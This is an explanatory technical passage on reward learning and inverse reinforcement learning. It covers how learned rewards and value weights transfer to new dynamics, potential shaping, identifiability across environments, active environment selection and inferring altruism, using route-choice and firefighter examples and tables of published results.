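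Giving each person a separate rationality parameter, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did, accounts for differences in how carefully people choose, provided they face enough different choices. It does not account for differences in the information they have. To address those, the observer can ask people what they expect from each route, or have them compare routes with the travel time and fuel use printed next to each. Printed figures remove most false beliefs about the options and much of the need to plan, but people may still be biased in how they read and weigh the figures, and their answers may not match how they drive. If two groups choose differently on the road but agree once they see the same figures, they probably had different information.

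## Using the learned rewards under new dynamics

Even after accounting for noise, false beliefs and biases, an observer knows only that the learned rewards and value weights fit the records. A city may want to use them to program a navigation system for each group of drivers or to predict how drivers will respond to a new bridge. Researchers describe both uses as making a reward "generalise to the dynamics", but they can fail for different reasons. The navigation system searches the existing roads for the highest-scoring route and may pick one that nobody ever compared with the alternatives. The bridge changes the road network, and a reward that explained every choice on the old network may give poor results on the new one.

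### Optimising the reward in the same environment

Suppose judges have compared ten routes, and the learned reward ranks all 45 pairs correctly. An eleventh route, a rutted quarry track that nobody has driven, is worse than the other ten, but the learned reward happens to score it highest. The reward still ranks 45 of the 55 possible pairs correctly, or 82%, but a policy trained to maximise it takes the quarry track on every trip.

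In their 2026 study of simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured the damage from such errors by training policies on each method's learned rewards, then scoring those policies with the true rewards. SVSL learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while SVSL-P and PbMORL also learn from new comparisons of trajectories that their own policies produce.

The study uses two standard measures, both based on a policy's average return on each value. With two values, these averages form a point such as (6, 4). One of the measures, the hypervolume, is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the policies' points. With policies at (6, 4) and (4, 6) and a reference point of (0, 0), the region is two overlapping rectangles with a combined area of 32. A policy that scores zero or less on either value adds nothing to the hypervolume.

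The maximum utility loss is the most that anyone could lose by having to choose from the learned policies $F$ instead of the best policies under the true rewards, $F^*$:

$$\text{loss} = \max_W \Big( \max_{\pi \in F^*} W \cdot \mathbf{R}(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in F} W \cdot \mathbf{R}(\pi) \Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{R}(\pi)$ is the policy's average return on each value. If $F^*$ contains both policies above and $F$ contains only the one at (6, 4), someone who cares only about the second value gets 4 instead of 6, so the loss is 2.

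Each method had more candidate weightings than it assigned to groups, so the table gives results both for all the candidates and for only those assigned.

| Environment | Rewards used for training | Hypervolume: all, groups | Utility loss: all, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | True rewards | 40.52, 40.52 | 0, 0 |
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0, 0 | 45.12, 46.65 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 35.35, 31.39 | 0.67, 1.24 |
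| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 38.98, 38.83 | 0.12, 0.17 |
| Multivalued Car | True rewards | 1.233, 1.233 | 0, 0 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL | 0.556, 0.475 | 14.76, 18.56 |
| Multivalued Car | PbMORL | 1.217, 1.191 | 1.10, 1.78 |
| Multivalued Car | SVSL-P | 1.197, 1.175 | 1.15, 1.52 |

The hypervolumes for Multivalued Car are in units of 100,000. The reference point is (0, 0) in Firefighters and (−40, −50, −50) in Multivalued Car, so hypervolumes from the two environments are not comparable.

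In Firefighters, SVSL had matched 91.5% of the agents' overall preferences, yet every policy trained on its rewards scored zero or less on at least one value. A competent firefighter finishes in about ten steps, but an episode can last 50, and no step scores below −1 on either value. To lose 45 points, a policy has to spend most of the episode on harmful or pointless actions, such as evacuating empty rooms. This could happen if the learned reward for one such action were slightly above zero, since a policy could then repeat it until time ran out.

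Asking agents to compare the policies' own trajectories seems to fix this, because an agent who sees a firefighter evacuating empty rooms will rank that trajectory last. SVSL-P reached 96% of the hypervolume achieved by training on the true rewards. But part of the improvement may come from the number of answers, since SVSL learned from 100 pairs per agent and SVSL-P's settings imply about 88,000 more. Giving SVSL the same number of pairs, drawn from the original mix of trajectories, would test this.

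In Multivalued Car, SVSL's hypervolume had a standard deviation of 0.51 around its mean of 0.556, so some runs probably produced decent policies and others almost useless ones. PbMORL and SVSL-P performed about equally well there, since the differences in their utility losses were smaller than the variation between runs.

Even with online questions, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's group weightings in Firefighters led to policies exactly on the true front, the set of policies that can't do better on one value without doing worse on the other. For PbMORL, the figure was 40.8%. The misses are small, since the hypervolume is 40.52, the area of a square with sides of about 6.4, and the loss is only 0.17. Still, more than half of the groups would get a policy that could do slightly better on one value they care about without doing worse on the other. Both measures are calculated over the whole set of learned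 policies, so they don't show whether a group gets the policy meant for it.

### A reward that fits until the dynamics change

Online questions correct errors only in the environment where the policies run. If the environment changes, a reward can fail even if it perfectly explained behaviour in the original environment.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leads to place x, action b earns 0 and leads to place y, and leaving either place earns nothing. An observer learns a different reward, which gives −1 for a, 0 for b and +2 for leaving x. Later, someone reroutes b so that it also leads to x.

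| Reward | Where b leads | Total for a | Total for b | Share choosing a at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | y | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Learned | y | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 | 73% |
| True | x | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Learned | x | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 27% |

No amount of data collected before the dynamics changed could distinguish the two rewards, but an agent that follows the learned reward under the new dynamics usually makes the wrong choice.

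The learned reward is the true one plus a potential, the kind of undetectable addition that the first section illustrated on the road map. Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999. Given any number $\phi(s)$ for each state, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

In the example, $\phi(x) = -2$ and $\phi$ is zero everywhere else. Entering x subtracts 2 from the agent's reward, and leaving it adds 2. These amounts cancel only if the agent receives both, but the formula applies the subtraction to the actions that led to x under the old dynamics. After the rerouting, an agent that takes b enters x without losing 2 and still gains 2 when it leaves.

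Some changes, such as closing a road, do no harm. The learned reward still adds and subtracts the same amounts along every remaining route, so any potential in it cancels. The potential may not cancel when a familiar action leads somewhere new, as when a ramp that used to join the highway now leads into a tunnel.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues catalogued which changes to a reward each kind of data fails to detect, and which of these matter for a given use. Besides potentials, they covered rewards that depend on chance outcomes. The highway in the previous section takes 1.9 hours when clear and 2.9 when jammed, or 2.1 on average. A reward that scores the actual time and one that scores 2.1 hours every day predict the same choices. If jams become as common as clear days, the true average rises to 2.4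 hours, but the second reward still scores 2.1. Drivers with efficiency weights between 0.57 and 0.73 will then switch to the city route, while the second reward predicts that they will stay on the highway.

A reward vector of the form $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ can have this problem because it scores an action before the random outcome occurs. The problem doesn't arise in Roadworld, which has no chance events. In environments that do, the observer can make "stuck in a jam" a separate state with its own score, so that a change in how often jams occur changes the dynamics but not the reward.

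Comparisons can reveal a potential that can't be detected from behaviour. A judge who compares only the first steps, a and b, will say that a is better, which contradicts their learned scores of −1 and 0. When the dynamics are deterministic, a potential changes a trajectory's total reward by the potential's value at the end minus its value at the start, so comparisons miss it only if this difference is the same for all the trajectories. Comparing randomly generated trajectories, which end in many different places, can therefore help reveal the potential, but a survey that asks only about complete commutes between the same home and the same office cannot.

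### What a second environment reveals

One early remedy was to restrict what the reward could depend on. In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed a version of adversarial IRL that learns a reward for states alone and a separate term that absorbs any potential. They discarded the second term before using the reward elsewhere. They proved that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and certain other conditions hold, including deterministic dynamics.

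In the example above, a state-only reward of 1 at x and 0 at y fits the original behaviour, but it predicts indifference between the two actions once both lead to x. A state-only reward suits Roadworld, where the reward depends on the road segment, but not professionalism, which depends on what the firefighter does.

The alternative is to watch the agent under different dynamics. Let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the unknown rewards for the two actions, and $e_x$ and $e_y$ the rewards for leaving x and y. If $\beta$ is known to be 1, the 73% share in the original environment shows that

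$$(r_a + e_x) - (r_b + e_y) = 1$$

When both actions lead to x, the exit reward cancels, so the same share implies $r_a - r_b = 1$. Subtracting gives $e_x = e_y$, which rules out the learned reward with its +2 for leaving x. The only remaining unknowns are a constant added to both actions and another added to both exits. Neither can affect a choice, because every trajectory contains one action and one exit.

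Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this works quite generally for agents that follow the exponential rule. Two environments determine a shared reward up to a constant if their dynamics, or the agents' discounting of later rewards, differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, explains the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way, because neither environment can then expose the change. Formally, it fails if non-constant $\phi$ and $\psi$ satisfy

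$$\gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s) = \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s') - \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, where $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the discount factors. There is one equation for every combination of state and action but only two unknowns per state, so solutions are unusual when actions have varied effects.

Two environments can meet this condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that in the second environment b leads to x only a fraction $q$ of the time. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the advantages of a over b that the observer estimates in the two environments, then

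$$e_x - e_y = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{q}$$

An error of 0.1 in $D_1$ causes an error of 0.1 in the answer when $q = 1$, but an error of 2 when $q = 0.05$, which is as large as the mistake the second environment was supposed to correct.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned this into a general measure of how much two environments differ in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The reward changes that can't be detected from behaviour in an environment form a subspace, like a plane within the space of all reward functions. Principal angles extend the notion of an angle between two planes to subspaces of any dimension. The smallest angle between two environments' subspaces is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both. If the second-smallest angle is also zero, some other change is undetectable in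 both too. They prove that the larger this second angle is, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to any other. They also show that if even the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one of the environments works well in the other, because nearly the same reward changes are undetectable in both.

Their earlier work showed that a reward learned in one environment isn't guaranteed to transfer exactly to even slightly different dynamics unless the observer narrows the class of possible rewards. Fixing the reward vector and searching only over value weights narrows that class drastically.

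Paul Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extend the identification results to any number of experts who share a reward. They also prove that identification can fail when there are exogenous variables, which change in the same way whatever the agent does. City air quality is nearly exogenous for a single driver, whose choice of route barely affects it. A driver's routes may therefore reveal very little about how much the driver values clean air, but a city considering a ban on diesel cars would need to know this.

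### Choosing which environment to observe

Observing people under several sets of dynamics takes a lot of work, so the choice of dynamics matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose from a fixed list. The expert then demonstrates the task under the chosen dynamics, following the exponential rule with a known $\beta$. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the aim is to find coefficients that work well under every set of dynamics on the list.

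For each environment, the method computes a matrix that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to changes in the coefficients. If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the matrix is $\beta$ times the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories. An environment therefore gives information about a combination of coefficients if the expert's trajectories differ in the corresponding combination of feature totals. These combinations make up the environment's identifiable subspace. In the example with x and y, the original environment identifies only $r_a + e_x - r_b - e_y$ and the rerouted one only $r_a - r_b$, so together they identify two combinations.

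The method first cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose the method has 100 units of information about one coefficient and 2 about another. Environment A would add 10 units about the first and 0.1 about the second, increases of 10% and 5%. Environment B would add 1 unit about each, increases of 1% and 50%. The method picks B, although A would add about five times as much information in total.

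This rule makes sense because the possible loss from using the learned reward under some dynamics is proportional to the information still to be gained there, as Villin and colleagues prove. The environment where the reward might do worst is therefore the most informative one to observe. As a result, the worst loss across the list falls roughly as $1/n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$. The rate depends on how many combinations of coefficients are identifiable, not on the length of the list.

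When the learned rewards are used under dynamics outside the list, the loss has a second term. This term comes from combinations of coefficients that matter under the new dynamics but that no environment on the list can identify. More demonstrations don't shrink it, so the observer has to add a new kind of environment to the list.

The expert's errors add a third term. If the expert acts on a slightly wrong idea of the goal, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, however many demonstrations there are. A wrong $\beta$ adds limited loss, because the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error. A 10% error adds at most 1% of a fixed amount, and a 30% error adds at most 9%. As the previous section explained, this tolerance does not extend to value weights that must sum to one during the search. The theory does not cover perfectly consistent experts, because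 we can infer how strong an expert's preferences are only from the noise in its choices.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 environments not on the list. One kind of list had environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree, and the other mixed near-duplicates with very unusual environments.

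| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied list | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, using several environments mattered far more than choosing them carefully. Active choice helped on the uneven list, where taking the environments in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. The last two rows don't fit the usual argument that rewards generalise better than copied behaviour, because with only one environment to learn from, copying the expert worked better than learning the expert's reward.

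Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 mazes with three goals each. When used from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100, but this version skips an initial phase that the proofs require. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no non-goal square is worth more than the others.

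In the mazes, an offline version that picks all the environments before seeing any demonstrations did worse than alternating between the two steps. This is discouraging for anyone studying a population from existing records, since most of that data comes from environments that nobody chose for being informative. Every expert in these tests was simulated, and the learner was given the exact dynamics.

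### Other people as part of the environment

When people interact, each person's environment includes the others. A cook who passes an onion to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may want the colleague to succeed. To separate these motives, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agent $i$'s reward in a group $g$ of $n$ agents as

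$$R_{g,i} = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \in g,\,k \ne i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ its altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ ignores the others, one with $\lambda_i = 1$ counts their average welfare as much as its own, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants them to do badly.

Suppose passing an onion is worth 0.5 in total to a cook whose partner gains 1 from it. The cook's own reward could be 0.5 with no altruism, or zero with an altruism of 0.5. If passing the onion is worth nothing to the same cook when the partner gains nothing from it, the cook's own reward is zero and the altruism is 0.5. This example takes the partners' rewards as known, but Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a stronger result for when all rewards and altruism levels are unknown. If a pool has one more agent than a group can hold, and the observer sees each agent in two groups,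 the behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every own reward up to a constant. The partners must behave differently enough to give the agent effectively different dynamics, a condition much like that of Cao and colleagues.

In randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, changing the groups reduced the error in estimated altruism from 0.352 to 0.024, with the same total number of demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is random guessing. Changing the groups helped less with another method, which assumes that agents follow the exponential rule in equilibrium. Its error was 0.059 with a single group and 0.040 with several. The simulated agents did follow that rule, which favoured this method.

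Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the separated rewards in a kitchen simulation. Three chefs, all selfish or slightly hostile to their partners, worked in pairs. The researchers inferred the chefs' own rewards and built an artificial partner whose altruism they could set to any level. Observing all three pairs reduced the error in how well the human-like chef fared with this partner from 0.330 to 0.025. With an older method that did not separate the chefs' own rewards from their altruism, increasing the partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes hurt it.

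The model assumes that agents know each other's rewards and treat every partner alike, but people often do neither. A parent may drive more gently with a child in the car than with a colleague, and an observer who sees both trips would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the passengers' wishes.

### Transfer across a population

None of these theorems covers a population whose members weigh shared values differently, so the implications for value systems are inferences and not published results. A group's learned reward combines an estimated reward vector $\hat{\mathbf{R}}$ with estimated weights $\hat W$, and its error splits into two parts:

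$$\hat W \cdot \hat{\mathbf{R}} - W \cdot \mathbf{R} = \hat W \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{R}} - \mathbf{R}) + (\hat W - W) \cdot \mathbf{R}$$

An error in the reward for one value affects every group that cares about that value. If the efficiency reward for the highway is still based on an average travel time of 2.1 hours after the average has risen to 2.4, the highway's score is 0.27 too high for a driver with an efficiency weight of 0.9 and 0.06 too high for one with a weight of 0.2.

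An error in the weights affects one group, and it can stay hidden as long as the values favour the same choices. For the Roadworld driver who ignored sustainability, the algorithm recovered weights of 0.447 on efficiency and 0.148 on sustainability instead of 0.67 and 0. If the city opened a tunnel that scored 0.2 higher on efficiency and 0.8 lower on sustainability than the old road, the tunnel would be 0.13 better by the true weights but 0.03 worse by the recovered ones. The error would then reverse the prediction, though it had barely shown on the old roads.

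Scaling can also cause errors when the observer divides each score by that of the worst path, as in Roadworld. If the slowest path takes four hours in one city and two in another, the same efficiency weight makes an hour count twice as much in the second city. An observer who moves weights to a new network has to keep the old scale or convert the weights.

If the reward vector is reliable, the method of Villin and colleagues, with the values as features, suggests a way to find the weights. For a choice between two routes, each trip gives $\beta^2 p(1-p)c^2$ units of information about the efficiency weight $w$, where $p$ is the probability of taking one of the routes and $c$ is how fast that route's advantage changes with $w$. For a driver with $w = 2/3$ and $\beta = 10$, the choice between the city route and the highway gives about 27 units. The choice between the two city streets from the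 previous section gives about 6, less than a quarter as much, because the streets differ less in time and fuel.

It is harder to say when combining data from people in different environments can identify rewards that data from one environment cannot. The identification theorems assume that everyone shares a single total reward, but people with different weights have different total rewards. Suppose Ana lives where b leads to y and takes a 73% of the time, while Ben lives where b leads to x and takes a only 27% of the time. If they have the same reward, it must give −1 for a and +2 for leaving x relative to y. But perhaps there are no exit rewards, and Ana prefers a while Ben prefers b. With only one person in each environment, we can't tell from their behaviour which explanation is right.

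To separate them, the observer needs something that connects the two places. People who have lived in both could provide that connection, which is why Villin and Dimitrakakis need to see each agent in two groups. Asking Ana and Ben to compare the same routes would also work, since matching answers would be evidence that they are like-minded. If they are, the observer can pool their behaviour and apply the theorems. Assuming that the two cities contain the same mix of people is risky, because people who care about clean air may move to places with good trains.

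The observer can combine Ana's and Ben's judgements about a single value even without showing that the two are like-minded. If they mean the same thing by comfort, Ana's comparisons of highways and Ben's comparisons of mountain roads both help to determine the comfort reward, provided some comparisons link the two kinds of road or a common set of features describes both. The observer can't combine their choices in this way to learn Ana's weights. If fuel and time always go together where Ana drives, her choices don't show how she weighs one against the other, and Ben's choices between fast and clean routes show only how he does. The observer could guess Ana's weights from what is typical of the population, but that guess would not be evidence about her own priorities.

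A change of rules can put the same people under two sets of dynamics. When a city installs speed cameras, speeding starts to lead to a fine, but drivers who already kept to the limit out of concern for safety have little reason to change. Records of driving from before and after the change could therefore help separate concern for safety from the desire to avoid fines. The observer would have to exclude the first weeks, while drivers are still learning where the cameras are, and assume that the campaign for the cameras did not itself change how much people care about safety.
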